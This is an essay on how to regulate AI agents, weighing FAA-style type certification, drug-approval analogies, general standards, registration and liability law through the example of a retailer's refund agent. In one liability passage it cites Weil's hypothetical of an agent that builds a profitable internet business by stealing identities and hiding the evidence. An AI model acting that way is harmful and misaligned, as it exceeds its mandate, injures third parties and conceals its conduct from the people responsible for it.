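Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made the best-known recent argument for copying aviation in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026). He wrote that AI rules should resemble those of the FAA, with the government able to block or reverse the release of a model that fails safety tests. He would limit this power to four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. *Certified Safe* (2024) had already developed a similar scheme based on the FAA's type certification of new aircraft. It argued that developing an advanced model resembles developing a new airplane, and that regulators could draw on decades of aviation experience.

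Supporters can point to aviation's excellent safety record. Gizmodo puts a passenger's risk of dying on a US airline at less than one in 98 million. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) notes that critical functions such as flight control must fail no more than once in a billion hours, and that AI rules contain no comparable number. It adds that no commercial crash has been traced to a failure in software certified under the main aviation standard. But that record does not cover software that meets its specification and is still dangerous, a gap that matters for AI. The flight control software involved in the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes largely followed a specification that was wrong.

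A regulator also could not show by testing that an agent fails at most once in a billion hours. That would take about three billion hours without a failure, or more than 340 years for 1,000 copies running continuously. Aviation engineers establish such rates partly by analyzing how each component can fail, and nobody can yet analyze a large model that way.

Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard scholar of drug regulation, doubts that approval suits advanced AI, at least in a simple form, because the product a regulator would approve is hard to define, the harms are deeply uncertain, and the risks may spread from one system to another (Carpenter, 2024). Drug trials work because a pill is the same in every pharmacy, but a model's behavior changes with its instructions and tools, so the regulator may approve a version that nobody uses.

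Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of seeking strict rules to lock in its own dominance. An established company can benefit from a good rule, so the accusation doesn't settle whether the rule is good, but it is a reason to check who writes the tests. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that OpenAI's plan for federal oversight was much more detailed about overriding state laws than about how to measure danger, where to set thresholds, or who would do the assessing, all of which any permit would rely on.

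Both sides of the debate over an "FAA for AI" mostly have airliners in mind. The FAA also issues drone waivers, which have produced much weaker evidence. Type certification involves a few manufacturers that spend years on each design, so it is a reasonable comparison for the companies that build the leading models. A retailer with a refund agent is more like the owner of a small drone. An "FAA for AI" would need to treat the two groups differently, because regulating retailers like Boeing would be unaffordable and regulating model developers like drone photographers would miss most of the danger.

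### Permits, standards and liability

If thousands of shops used refund agents, an agency would receive thousands of applications with nearly the same twelve provisions. The FAA had this problem with night flight and solved it with a general rule. An AI regulator could do the same from the start, without requiring a licence, by making every business above a certain size log its agents' actions, limit their credentials, test the off switch and report incidents. Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer but it contains the answers* makes the related point that the duties a licence imposes matter more to the public than its control over who may enter a business.

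A general rule can also include a power to stop a dangerous agent at once. Without permits, though, the agency would not know in advance who is operating, and there would be no fixed date on which operators must again bear the burden of proof. A short registration with the company's name, the agent's task and an emergency contact would tell the agency who is operating at much lower cost. Even registration needs some care, since the Stanford essay *AI Regulation* warns that proposals for disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing can all be technically or institutionally unworkable.

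Another possibility is to let businesses run agents as they like and make them pay for any harm. Law professor Gabriel Weil argues for this in *The Case for AI Liability* (2025). He says an approval system needs regulators to decide in advance which risks are acceptable, although experts disagree deeply about them, whereas courts only have to deal with harm that has occurred. A company also has little reason to do more once it has its permit, while one that must pay for every injury keeps looking for cheap ways to prevent the next. Kretschmer, Kretschmer and colleagues (2023), in *The risks of risk-based AI regulation*, likewise favor liability over the EU's approach of sorting systems by risk.

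Sparks from trains used to set fire to crops beside the track. As *Principles For Product Liability (With Application To AI)* explains, a ban would stop the fires but could also stop trains worth far more than the crops. If the railway has to pay for the fires, it will keep running trains only where they are worth more than the damage, and no official has to work out where that is.

Ordinary liability law has a gap when an agent does something that nobody intended. Weil imagines a user who tells an agent to start a profitable internet business, which the agent does by stealing identities and hiding the evidence. The user was not careless, and the victims would have to prove that the developer neglected a particular precaution. A Rhode Island bill that Weil helped design would make the developer pay if the same conduct by a human would be unlawful and neither the user nor a company that modified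 the model could have foreseen it.

For the refund agent, liability and self-interest already do much of what a permit would. The retailer loses money on improper refunds, so it has reason to look for them. It has less reason to look for customers whom the agent wrongly refuses, and someone who is owed $40 will rarely sue. Liability is also a weak deterrent when the damage exceeds what the company could pay, and it comes late, as the fines against Cruise did.

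A victim also needs evidence of what the agent did, and the logs and incident reports in the draft permit would help a court as much as a regulator. A general record-keeping standard and liability would therefore strengthen each other, and together they would probably protect the retailer's customers better than a permit that nobody had time to enforce.

A permit is worthwhile when an agent's mistakes would be severe and irreversible, and when there are few enough operators for officials to read their reports. An agent that switches equipment on a power grid meets both conditions, and so does a laboratory's test of hacking agents with their safeguards off. The refund agent meets neither while it can only return up to $200 to the card that paid. If the retailer let it send any amount to any account, its mistakes could immediately become severe and irreversible, without any change to the model.
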